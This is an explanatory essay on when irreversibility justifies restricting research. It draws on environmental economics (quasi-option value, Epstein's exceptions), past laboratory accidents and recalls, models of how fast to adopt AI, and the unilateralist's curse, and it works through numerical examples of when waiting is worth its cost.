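# Irreversibility as grounds for restricting risky research, and the limits of the nuclear weapons analogy

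## What makes a research consequence irreversible

Governments, funders and scientific bodies sometimes restrict a line of research because of what its results might do. They may attach a condition to one grant, set rules about who may hold a dangerous virus, or impose a moratorium, a temporary halt to a whole kind of research. People who argue for such limits usually point to accidents or misuse. Some also point to irreversibility, meaning that certain results, once they exist or circulate, will remain whatever anyone decides later. Biologists have debated irreversibility in disputes about altered poxviruses and influenza viruses. Economists and environmental lawyers have debated it for longer, in disputes about forests, species and the climate, and have done much of the careful work on the concept.

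A funder or regulator has to decide whether it may limit research solely because the consequences could be irreversible, even if everyone doing the work is competent and honest. Competence and honesty make a bad outcome less likely, but they can't bring back a virus that has spread or a method that thousands of people have read. The word "irreversible" also carries alarm, though, and people often use it without defining it. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 scientific articles that relied on the idea of irreversibility or its opposite, and finds that about three quarters gave no definition. Of another 319 articles that used the words only in passing, more than a third attached a warning to them.

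For research policy, a consequence is irreversible if no one can undo it, or if undoing it would take so many resources or so much time that it would be pointless.

### Two senses of irreversibility

Taken literally, "irreversible" applies to everything. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that because time runs one way, an afternoon of tennis is as unrecoverable as a felled forest. A five-year delay to an oil project is also irreversible, because nobody can go back and use the oil during those years. Whether an act counts as irreversible depends largely on how people describe it. A later government can remove a road, but it can't change the fact that the road was built in May.

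Sunstein keeps two narrower senses of irreversibility. The first is a loss of flexibility. An authority that preserves an old redwood forest this year can still log it next year, but an authority that logs it cannot undo that choice, whatever it learns later. Economists measure part of this loss as quasi-option value, the gain in expected value from postponing an irreversible act until more is known. The second sense concerns uniqueness. When people call the extinction of a tiger species irreversible, they mean that nothing else, including any sum of money, could replace it. Sunstein adds that a unique thing need not have infinite value. People trade unique things, including their own friendships, against other goods all the time.

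The two senses of irreversibility lead to different advice. Loss of flexibility is a reason to spend money or accept delay now to keep a choice open. Loss of something unique does not dictate a particular policy, but it is a reason not to treat the loss as something that other benefits can simply offset. Sunstein developed both senses for environmental law and, in *Irreversibility* (2010), applied them to public health, with avian flu, genetically modified food and the overuse of antibiotics among his examples. Most disputes about research concern flexibility, because people fear that a result will remove their ability to choose. A proposal to wipe out a wild species by genetic means would raise both concerns.

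### Irreversible and severe

Irreversibility alone is too broad a test for restricting research, because every death is irreversible. Any experiment that could kill a technician would qualify, and the idea would add nothing to ordinary laboratory safety. Sunstein concedes that in such cases irreversibility is just one aspect of how serious the harm is. He also notes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but calls for no special precaution. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) had already proposed separate principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm. When the harm is irreversible and its size is unknown, regulators should spend resources to keep the option of preventing it later. When it is catastrophic, they should take extra precautions against the worst case.

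Two accidents from the late 1970s show why the properties need separate treatment. In 1979 workers at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged exhaust filter without replacing it, and anthrax spores drifted over the neighbourhood. The official Soviet count was 66 deaths. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) treats that count as unreliable. Anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, and the outbreak was over in about six weeks. In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus had reappeared in China and the Soviet Union after about twenty years. It caused mostly mild illness in people under 21 and spread worldwide. The anthrax was far worse for any one patient, but no health authority could have ended the influenza outbreak.

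Dhawan and colleagues attribute the 1977 virus to a laboratory accident, while *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* gives human negligence only as the likely cause. The evidence is indirect, chiefly that the virus closely matched strains from around 1950, as if it had been stored frozen. The doubt matters for assigning blame, but it doesn't change what the episode shows about irreversibility, because a virus of natural origin would have been just as hard to withdraw.

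The useful test for a research proposal is whether people who recognise the harm could still stop the process that produces it. They could in the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, despite the terrible loss of life, but not in the 1977 influenza outbreak.

The test also applies to the restriction. Sunstein argues that every option in a decision may carry irreversible losses. A country that cuts its fossil fuel use by building nuclear plants, for example, takes on the permanent risks of those plants. A halt to vaccine research can likewise lead to deaths that no later change of policy can undo. The risk of irreversible loss from one option is therefore a reason to check the alternatives for the same risk, and does not settle the decision by itself.

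### Degrees of irreversibility

Irreversibility is usually a matter of degree. Forests can grow back, for example, and Sunstein suggests that for most environmental damage the sensible question is how much reversal would cost. Buhr and colleagues make a related distinction between relative irreversibility, where a change is permanent on the timescale that people care about, and categorical irreversibility, where no return is possible, as with extinction.

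Whether a research result counts as irreversible can depend on the timescale, so a claim of irreversibility is incomplete unless it specifies a period. Buhr and colleagues reproduce two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In the panel's fifth assessment, a change is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. In the sixth, recovery must take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". The 1977 influenza spread within about a year, and its descendants circulated until 2009, when a different H1N1 virus displaced them. It was therefore irreversible by the earlier definition. By the later one, it was irreversible for a health minister who plans ten years ahead but not for someone who thinks in centuries.

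It also needs a party. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, define a change as irreversible *for* someone, and set three conditions:

- the effects will probably last for that party's lifetime or longer;
- the party lacks the means to undo them and cannot acquire those means;
- the change destroys something that the party has reason to regard as without substitute, or creates something that it has reason to regard as without functional equivalent.

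Their example is a 99-year land lease that the government of Tanzania grants to a foreign investor. The lease is a long contract for the country, but it is permanent for the farmers who worked the land. Similarly, a laboratory that has sent samples to a hundred others cannot make them destroy those samples, though the governments of the receiving laboratories perhaps can.

Pols and Romijn are right to include creation, because environmental writers think mainly of things that people destroy, and research mostly adds things to the world. Their third condition fits creation badly, though. On a strict reading, the 1977 virus would not count as irreversible, since another influenza A virus was circulating at the time and was arguably a functional equivalent. Yet the 1977 virus was irreversible because nobody could remove it. For research, the first two conditions almost entirely determine whether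 a consequence is irreversible.

Their requirement that the change depart from a stable state of affairs is also relevant to research. They imagine the last tigers about to kill the last antelopes, where the only way to save the antelopes is to kill the tigers. One species will vanish whatever anyone does, so irreversibility gives no reason to prefer either course. Similarly, if a second laboratory, or nature, is about to produce the same result anyway, restricting the first laboratory only delays it, though the delay may still be worthwhile.

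### Finding the irreversible step

A research result reaches the world in stages. Researchers do an experiment, which may create an organism or a system, and publish the method. Someone then releases a product, and people use it at scale. The outcome becomes irreversible once nobody who wants to stop it can. This happens at different stages for different kinds of research, and a restriction that takes effect afterward is of little use.

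Laboratory samples of an organism can usually still be found and destroyed while they are in a freezer, as an accident with the H2N2 influenza virus showed. H2N2 caused the pandemic of 1957–58 and stopped circulating in 1968, so people born later have no immunity to it. Between October 2004 and March 2005 a contractor mistakenly put it into routine test kits, which went to 3,747 laboratories in 18 countries. Canadian scientists recognised the strain in March, and on 12 April the World Health Organization asked every recipient to destroy its samples. A week later CIDRAP News' *Some H2N2 virus samples lost in transit* (2005) reported that American laboratories had destroyed 98 per cent of theirs, but investigators were still looking for parcels in Mexico, South Korea and Lebanon. The organisations that ran the tests had accounted for every sample by 3 May, according to the US Centers for Disease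 Control and Prevention's *Destruction of influenza A (H2N2) proficiency testing samples* (2005). There were no confirmed illnesses.

The recall worked because there was a list of recipients, the samples stayed in their vials, and almost nobody had a motive to keep one. It still relied on written assurances. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, allows for losses where outsiders can never know whether a repair was sufficient, and confirming that samples were destroyed poses nearly the same problem.

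A laboratory escape can still be contained after someone is infected. In 2003 and 2004 the SARS coronavirus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. Dhawan and colleagues report that in the Singapore case 25 contacts were quarantined at home and no one else was infected. In Beijing the virus passed through three generations of cases and killed one person before quarantine, which officially covered 747 people, ended the chain. SARS was a favourable case because people seldom carried it without symptoms. If a virus spreads silently, its escape may become irreversible before anyone knows there has been an accident.

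Unlike a physical object, information can be copied easily, and the original stays where it was. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for humans. This was gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. *Dual-use decision making* recounts that an American advisory board first recommended that the journals leave out key details of the method, then withdrew that advice in 2012 after the groups revised their papers. Fouchier had described his work at a conference in Malta before the board took up the papers. The method was still private, but people knew that one existed, and that knowledge may be very useful to a skilled rival.

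Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, conclude from cases like this one that people should make the decision before the experiment where they can, because a late attempt at secrecy draws attention to what it is meant to hide. But researchers may not foresee a dangerous result. Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse numbers added an immune gene to the mousepox virus, and found that the new virus killed vaccinated mice. This raised the worry that the same change might let smallpox overcome its vaccine. Other scientists at the same institution said that anyone could have predicted the result. If the team really did not, then the experiment itself was the irreversible step for that piece of knowledge. Destroying the virus stock afterwards, as some researchers are said to have done after similar surprises, does not remove the idea.

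Withholding a result, by contrast, is reversible. In 2013 a team that believed it had found a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise kept the genetic sequence out of public databases. When other laboratories eventually received the strain, their results contradicted the claim about the antitoxins. Secrecy had delayed that correction, and it could have delayed a treatment if the toxin had been what the team feared. But the team could still have published the sequence later, whereas publication would have been permanent.

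The faster people take up a product, the less harm a recall can prevent. In April 1955 the American firm Cutter Laboratories shipped batches of polio vaccine that contained live virus. About 400,000 people received the firm's vaccine in ten days. The authorities withdrew it on 27 April, which prevented further injections, but the incident left 164 people severely paralysed and killed 10, including relatives and other contacts of the vaccinated children.

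Starting a project can create a weaker kind of irreversibility. Sunstein discusses a 1989 opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, on public works that begin before anyone has studied their environmental effects. Breyer thought the danger was partly psychological, because officials seldom tear down what they have nearly finished. A funder is physically able to cancel a research programme with a new building and forty staff, but a review is more likely to change the outcome if it happens before construction.

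### Five cases

Three of the cases below involve gene drives, mirror bacteria and model weights. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population from a small release. Mirror bacteria would be a form of mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Nobody has made one, and part of the worry is that immune systems might fail to recognise them. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence model, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

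| Case | What someone could still recall | Who could do it | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmissible pathogen made in a laboratory | The stocks; after an escape, the chain of infection | The laboratory or its regulator; then health authorities, by quarantine | Until cases outrun the tracing of contacts |
| Gene drive released in the wild | The caged animals; after release, perhaps the drive's effect, by means of a second drive that leaves its own genes behind | The developer or the licensing authority | For a self-spreading drive, until the released animals breed with wild ones |
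| Published weapon design | The manuscript; after publication, only the materials needed to build the weapon | Authors, journal or government; then whoever controls the materials | Until an outside reader keeps a copy |
| Mirror bacteria | The research programme; if it succeeded, the contained cultures | Funders and laboratories | Until cells that can survive outdoors escape |
| Downloadable model weights | The download link and future versions | The developer or the hosting site | Until the first outside download |

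The entries are judgements, and a design detail can change them. For example, geneticists have proposed gene drives that would die out after some generations, and these would stay recoverable for longer. A single case can also contain two irreversible steps. A laboratory can incinerate a dangerous virus, but its staff and the readers of its paper will still know how to build it.

The third row shows that a release of information can be irreversible without causing irreversible harm. Lewis and colleagues observe that even if everyone knew exactly how to make nuclear weapons, only large, state-like actors could feasibly build them, while one person could exploit a flaw in banking software. A nuclear design can't be recalled once it is released, but building a bomb also requires material that few can make. Using a released software flaw or model weights requires only a computer, which many more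 people have.

### Dual use and the objects of restriction

Most dangerous research is dual use, meaning that the knowledge, materials or equipment involved can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, so a regulator cannot forbid all of it without losing the benefits. The mutations that let H5N1 spread between ferrets show an attacker what to build, but they also show public health laboratories what to look for in wild birds. The mousepox paper suggested a way round the smallpox vaccine, and it also prompted work on drugs that would not depend on the vaccine. Lewis and colleagues conclude that no bright line separates purely harmful biological information from the rest. The value of the information also depends on who is likely to read it, since a small group might never reach a finding that a sophisticated state would reach unaided.

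The benefits and dangers of research often arise at different steps, so it matters which activity a restriction covers. A limit on research stops the experiment or sets conditions on it. A 2014 American policy, for example, required extra oversight for seven types of experiment when they used an organism on a short list. A limit on materials uses licences and export controls to govern who may hold or ship a pathogen or toxin. A limit on publication lets the work proceed but restricts what researchers may disclose, through government classification or an editor's decision. A limit on deployment allows the work and its publication but forbids release or use, as when a regulator permits a gene drive in caged mosquitoes but refuses a field trial.

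People sometimes choose the wrong kind of limit. The Dutch government tried to apply export control, which is designed mainly for goods, to Fouchier's influenza paper. Lewis and colleagues think this mismatch occurs across biology, where security rules still focus on physical material although the greater hazard increasingly lies in information. If the irreversible step is field release, limiting deployment can be enough, and laboratory research can continue. If the experiment itself is the irreversible step, only a limit on research can prevent it, but that limit also sacrifices the most benefit.

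Nuclear policy is the usual model for restrictions of this kind, but people often confuse two parts of it, arms control and non-proliferation. Arms control sets limits between states that already have the weapons, as the American and Soviet agreements on missile numbers did. Non-proliferation tries to prevent new states from acquiring them, which is the central purpose of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. *Approaching irreversibility in global nuclear politics* finds that participants in disarmament and arms control have used the term "irreversibility" in different and sometimes conflicting ways. In this field it usually describes a desirable outcome, disarmament that no government could later reverse. The obstacle is that a state that dismantles its warheads still knows how to build more. A proposal to stop a line of research before anyone has succeeded at it is closer to non-proliferation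 than to arms control, except that nobody yet has the thing whose spread it would prevent.

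## Working out whether waiting is worth its cost

Going ahead with research may be the better choice even when a consequence could be irreversible. Waiting delays the benefits of the research and may lose some of them for good, so it has to bring some benefit in return. In the 1970s, economists writing about wild land worked out what that benefit is, and their reasoning applies to any act that nobody can undo.

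### The two-period model

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. Fisher and Hanemann restate it more simply in *Option Value* (1989). A planner controls a tract of wild land and can preserve or develop it in each of two periods, but development is permanent. The planner knows the benefits of each use in the first period. The benefits in the second period depend on something still unknown, written θ, such as whether a wild plant on the land will prove useful to farmers.

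The planner wants the highest expected benefit, meaning the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let B₁ and B₂ be the benefits in the two periods, with 1 for developed land and 0 for preserved land, and let E stand for expected value. The possible totals are:

- **Develop now:** B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]
- **Preserve now and learn nothing:** B₁(0) + the larger of E[B₂(0, θ)] and E[B₂(1, θ)]
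- **Preserve now and learn θ before the second period:** B₁(0) + E[the larger of B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ)]

A planner who preserves the land but learns nothing has to choose the use that is better on average. A planner who preserves it and learns θ can choose the better use in each case, so the average value is at least as high. The difference between the two averages is the quasi-option value. It is zero if the same use is better whatever θ turns out to be. A planner who develops now gets none of it, because the information arrives too late to change the decision.

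Fisher and Hanemann illustrate this with a wild relative of corn that botanists found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant grows back every year and is immune to several major corn viruses. Using partly hypothetical figures, they put the expected future benefit of developing the land at about $3.1 billion and that of preserving it at about $0.8 billion. The option value came to $0.33 billion, so the immediate gain from development would have to exceed that to justify developing at once. A planner who compared only the averages would develop at once for any immediate gain, however small. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used only the averages.

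Quasi-option value depends on three conditions, which the OECD's *Quasi-option value* sets out in a guide to cost-benefit analysis:

- **Uncertainty:** the decision maker does not know how large the benefits or harms will be.
- **Irreversibility:** at least one of the choices closes off others.
- **Learning during the wait:** delay brings information that could change the decision.

If any of these is missing, there is no quasi-option value. Fisher explains that the option to postpone is valuable only because the decision maker will learn new information, which is useful only because they will still be free to act on it.

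The argument holds even if the planner is risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between a sure gain of 10 and a 50% chance of 20. It doesn't require suspicion of the researchers either, because the calculation doesn't depend on their character. If the uncertainty is about how an altered virus would behave, the case for waiting is just as strong when the best laboratory in the world proposes the experiment.

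### A worked example

Suppose a research project would bring a benefit of 10 units but has a 5 per cent chance of carrying a hidden hazard that would cause an irreversible loss of 150. The expected value of acting now is 10 − (0.05 × 150) = 2.5. This is positive, so a funder who considered only expected value would approve the project.

Waiting a year would cut the benefit to 9 and leave the possible loss unchanged. If nobody learns anything in that year, waiting is worth 9 − 7.5 = 1.5, which is 1 less than going ahead now.

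Now suppose that scientists study the hazard during the year. If it exists, they detect it with probability *s*, and they never raise a false alarm. The funder cancels the project if they find the hazard and goes ahead if they don't. There are three possible outcomes:

- There is no hazard (95 per cent), and the project brings 9.
- There is a hazard and the study detects it (5 per cent × *s*), so the funder cancels and the result is 0.
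- There is a hazard and the study misses it (5 per cent × (1 − *s*)), and the result is 9 − 150 = −141.

Waiting is therefore worth 8.55 − 7.05(1 − *s*), or 1.5 + 7.05*s*. With a perfect study (*s* = 1), it is worth 8.55, more than three times the value of acting now. The two options break even when *s* is about 0.14, so waiting a year is worthwhile even if the study would miss six out of seven hazards.

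In this example the quasi-option value is 7.05*s*, which the funder has to weigh against the delay cost of 1. Some economists subtract the delay cost first. In the OECD chapter, quasi-option value is the gain over the best immediate decision, and with a perfect study that gain would be 6.05 here. Both definitions lead to the same decision.

If a study that caught every hazard also wrongly flagged a fifth of the safe projects, waiting would be worth 6.84 instead of 8.55, which is still far better than acting now. If the funder could start the project and withdraw it without harm as soon as the study found a hazard, starting at once would be worth 9.5 with a perfect study, and waiting would be a mistake. Waiting for the study also gains nothing if the funder would go ahead whatever it found.

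The same reasoning limits how long a halt should last. Suppose each further year costs another 1, and each year's study has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding the hazard if there is one. If the first year's study finds nothing, the probability of a hazard falls from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent, and a second year of waiting is still worthwhile. If the second year's study also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 1.3 per cent. A third year would then bring an expected gain of about 0.93, which is less than its cost of 1, so the funder should go ahead. A halt that nobody ever lifts is worth 0, which is less than the value of acting at once. This is one reason to set exit conditions for a moratorium at the start.

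Real estimates of quasi-option value vary widely. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty about their value justified more conservation, but this mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation they wanted for giving up a year of learning came to more than 75 per cent of what they would pay on average for the improvement. The evidence is thin, and none of it concerns research policy. In the worked example, quasi-option value is large because the possible loss is 15 times the benefit, so anyone who disputes the conclusion would do best to start with that ratio and with *s*.

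### When better information does not favour caution

Expecting to learn more is not always a reason to take more care to keep options open. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) showed this by comparing decisions that differed only in how much the decision maker would learn before the next choice.

When the choice is all or nothing, the prospect of better information never favours the irreversible act, because learning more later doesn't change the value of the act and can raise but not lower the value of waiting. The same is true of some choices about how much to do. In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to turn irreversibly into highways. The more the planner will know before the next decision, the less land it makes sense to pave now.

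In Epstein's example of a saver, better information later can lead to more of an irreversible act now. A person divides their wealth between three periods without yet knowing what return a later investment will bring. Spending is the irreversible act, because money spent now is gone. Better information about the return is a reason to save more, because the saver will be able to put the money to better use. But it also improves the saver's prospects, which is a reason to spend more now. The outcome depends on the saver's relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to someone as they get richer. Better information leads to more saving if this measure is below 1 and more spending if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel out.

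Epstein's general condition concerns how the benefit of holding back a little more now varies with the decision maker's later beliefs. Better information makes those beliefs more extreme, in one direction or the other. If the benefit is a convex function of the beliefs, meaning that its average over two extremes is at least as high as its value in the middle, better information favours caution. If the function is concave, so that the middle value is at least as high as the average, better information favours acting more freely. If it is neither, the result depends on the particular information.

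Later economists disagree about how often these exceptions matter. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, note that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a case that fails it may still favour caution. They think the true exceptions are special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution does fail when people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning they are very reluctant to accept less in one period in return for more in another. The case for caution holds whenever information is worth more to someone who has kept more flexibility.

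Epstein's exceptions could affect a decision about how much of a risky kind of research to allow each year, but not a decision about whether to allow a single experiment, because that choice is all or nothing. For example, a regulator might accept only a certain total risk over ten years. If a much better screening test is due next year, each later experiment will use up less of that total, so the regulator may reasonably allow more experiments now.

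### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In all of these models, information arrives whether or not anyone acts. That assumption was reasonable for the wild corn, because botanists learn about a plant by studying it, and clearing its habitat would teach them nothing. But the harms of some technologies become apparent only when people use them. Two economic models of generative artificial intelligence (AI), which produces text and images, reach different conclusions because they are based on different assumptions about whether learning about harms requires use.

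In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have seriously harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and they go on causing damage. The planner is risk-neutral and becomes more optimistic with every year that passes without a disaster.

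The best policy in this model is gradual adoption, slow at first and faster later. A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss from a disaster, so the least dangerous sectors go first. In one illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume an initial 20 per cent chance that a disaster will eventually happen and, if it does, an average of 20 years before it arrives. They also assume that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. With these figures, the chance of a disaster falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one, and full adoption takes about 40 years.

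A more powerful technology can justify slower adoption. When Acemoglu and Lensman raise the growth rate of the new technology from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth increases the damage a disaster would do. It also means that a short delay gives up a smaller share of the total benefit, because more of that benefit lies in the distant future. This result depends on their assumption that damage grows in step with the technology's abilities, and they note that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

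Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. Gans (2024) questions this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by use, where people can discover a harm only by adopting the technology, and are more likely to discover it the more widely they adopt it.

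Suppose that full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 4 in each period. The expected net benefit in the first period is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so a planner who looked only at that period would refuse. But full use shows whether the technology is harmful, and the planner can withdraw it before the second period if it is. There is a 70 per cent chance that it is harmless and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, so the expected gain from that period is 0.7. Adopting at once is therefore worth 0.5 overall, because the information gained in the first period is worth more than the small expected loss.

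This works because the planner can withdraw the technology. The table applies Gans's model to the same benefit and damage, and shows how much of the technology the planner should adopt in the first period. The laboratory study in the last column has a 50% chance of detecting harm if there is any. If it finds none, the planner adopts the technology fully in the second period.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning by use, reversible adoption | Learning by use, irreversible adoption | Laboratory study, irreversible adoption |
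|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | All | About two-thirds | None |
| 26% | None | All | Just under half | None |
| 30% | None | All | None | None |

If adoption is irreversible and people learn by using the technology, an optimistic planner holds back a little and a mildly pessimistic one tries it on a limited scale. If people can learn in a laboratory instead, the planner should wait for the results in all three cases. The models' recommendations therefore differ because the models make different assumptions about whether learning requires use. Acemoglu and Lensman concede in their conclusion that early adoption might help people learn, and that it might also increase the risk.

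For a given research proposal, the practical question is where the information would come from. Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory, but less well when harm depends on how people respond to a product, as with a social media algorithm. The harms he mainly has in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, usually build up gradually, so a government would have some time to react.

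Learning by use is much harder to defend for anything that spreads by itself. In both models, damage is proportional to adoption, so a small trial risks only a small loss. But releasing a virus or a self-spreading gene drive in one district could eventually do as much harm as releasing it everywhere, and the loss would have happened by the time anyone learned it was harmful.

Sometimes the only way to find out whether something is dangerous is to make it. Scientists can't be sure that a set of mutations will let a virus spread between mammals until they test a virus that has them, and if it does spread, they have already made the dangerous virus. In such cases *s* is close to zero unless scientists can learn something from harmless relatives of the virus, isolated proteins or computer models. A moratorium that also stopped this safer work would remove the main reason for waiting.

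### Precaution and the losses it causes

People who want to restrict research often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has many versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is a modest claim, since few people think governments should act only when they are certain. Stronger versions require anyone who proposes a risky activity to show first that it is safe.

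Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance because regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so every option is ruled out. A government that must avoid any step that might cause serious harm can neither approve a new drug nor refuse it. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, he proposes a narrower Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators pay a premium to keep their options open. He bases the premium on option value, so it has a limit, and regulators can ask whether a restriction costs more than the flexibility is worth.

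In the worked example, that limit depends heavily on the quality of the study. With a perfect study, waiting is better as long as the delay reduces the project's benefit of 10 by less than about 7.4. With a study that detects only one hazard in five, the limit is about 1.4.

Sunstein's objection also applies to his own narrower rule, because a restriction can cause irreversible losses. Drug approval is a standard example. A regulator who demands more trials protects patients from a drug that may be dangerous, but if the drug is safe and effective, some people will have died waiting for it. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients whom earlier approval would have saved. The OECD chapter describes a similar problem with climate policy. Governments may be unable to recover money they spend on cutting emissions, but if they wait for better science, the warming that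 happens in the meantime may be irreversible.

If one unit in the worked example stands for a thousand lives, the project is a treatment that would save 10,000 people, or 9,000 if it were delayed by a year, and the hidden hazard, if present, would kill 150,000. With a perfect study, waiting saves 8,550 lives on average, against 2,500 for acting now. But if the study would detect only one hazard in ten, waiting saves about 2,200 on average, roughly 300 fewer than acting now. Deaths during the delay are as permanent as deaths from the hazard, so the regulator has to count both.

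The losses from a delay, however, build up year by year, and the regulator can stop them from growing by lifting the restriction, whereas the loss from a released pathogen may come all at once, with no later chance to limit it. This difference favours a short delay to carry out a good study, but it does not support an open-ended ban, which keeps adding losses after the studies have stopped finding anything new.

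### When no probabilities can be given

The worked example assumes a 5 per cent chance of a hazard, but for a new kind of organism or technology, nobody may have any real basis for such a number. The OECD chapter points out that waiting can still be useful, because research may reveal the probabilities. If nothing could reduce the ignorance, however, waiting gains nothing, and the choice is between going ahead and giving up the project.

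One rule for such cases is maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked example, the worst outcome of acting now is −140. The worst outcome of waiting for an imperfect study is −141, because the study may miss the hazard and the benefit is smaller by then. The worst outcome of abandoning the project is 0, so under maximin the project should be abandoned, even if the hazard is extremely unlikely. Maximin is therefore a poor argument for a moratorium unless the study is certain to find any hazard that exists. Sunstein allows a role for maximin when regulators can't assign probabilities, but he wants them to consider how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much they would give up to avoid it.

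A committee can also calculate how high the probability of a hazard would have to be to change the decision. In the worked example, waiting is better than acting now if that probability multiplied by *s* is more than about 0.7 per cent. If the study would detect half of all hazards (*s* = 0.5), waiting is justified when the probability of a hazard is more than about 1.4 per cent. Committee members who disagree about whether the probability is 2 per cent or 6 per cent can still agree that it is above 1.4 per cent.

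If the hazard is more than about 6.7 per cent likely, acting now has a negative expected value, so the choice is between waiting and abandoning the project. At 10 per cent, the study would have to detect at least 43 per cent of hazards to make waiting worthwhile.

The threshold also falls as the possible loss grows. If the loss were 1,500 instead of 150, waiting would be better than acting now once the probability multiplied by *s* exceeded about 0.07 per cent. For a loss as great as human extinction, the threshold is so close to zero that almost any imaginable hazard would exceed it, so the calculation can no longer separate serious proposals for restriction from fanciful ones. The regulator then has to ask whether there is evidence for a specific way the harm could happen, and whether a study could test it.

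## Justifying limits on researchers who are trusted

A regulator who trusts every researcher in a field may still have good reasons to limit their work. One well-meaning person out of many can decide to make a finding public. Small accident risks add up over many laboratories and years. Researchers get the credit for a discovery, but people outside the laboratory would bear most of the harm from a serious accident. Researchers also usually assess the dangers of their own experiments. None of these reasons implies bad faith or incompetence, and each supports a different kind of restriction.

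### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, the act happens more often than it should, because the agent most optimistic about it decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

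Suppose publishing a finding has a true value of −1, so it would do more harm than good. Each scientist who has the finding estimates the value of publishing it, with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A scientist publishes if their estimate is above 0.

- **One scientist** publishes only if their error is greater than +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time.
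- **Ten scientists** all stay silent with probability 0.84¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, so at least one of them publishes 82 per cent of the time.

The group would return to 16 per cent if each of the ten published only when their estimate was above about 1.1. This higher threshold would rarely suppress a clearly good finding. If the true value were +1, at least one of the ten would still publish more than 99 per cent of the time.

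The trouble in this model comes from the number of people who can act. Nobody is selfish or biased, and their estimates are correct on average. Something similar may have happened in Australia in 1859, when the landowner Thomas Austin imported one or two dozen wild rabbits for hunting. Many others could have done so but had not. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse is milder for reversible acts, since others can work to undo the mistake.

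The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a project. If ten reviewers each had a veto over a project with a true value of +1, and made the same kind of errors in judging it, the project would go ahead only about 18 per cent of the time. A regulator who gives everyone a veto to counter the curse would therefore stop too much good research.

### Three ways of conforming

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, to the point where the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to do this.

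The obvious first step is collective deliberation, in which everyone shares their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But the scientists may not know who else has the finding, and telling others about it may be the disclosure they are worried about. They may also still disagree after a full discussion.

The second way, which Bostrom and colleagues call meta-rationality, doesn't require communication. Each scientist adjusts their estimate of the finding's value by assuming that everyone else who has it has decided against publishing. If the true values of such findings are spread evenly around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the scientists' errors in estimating them have the same standard deviation, the best threshold for publication is 0.54 for two scientists and 1 for four. Scientists must guess how many others have the finding, and few people could do the calculation for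 a real decision.

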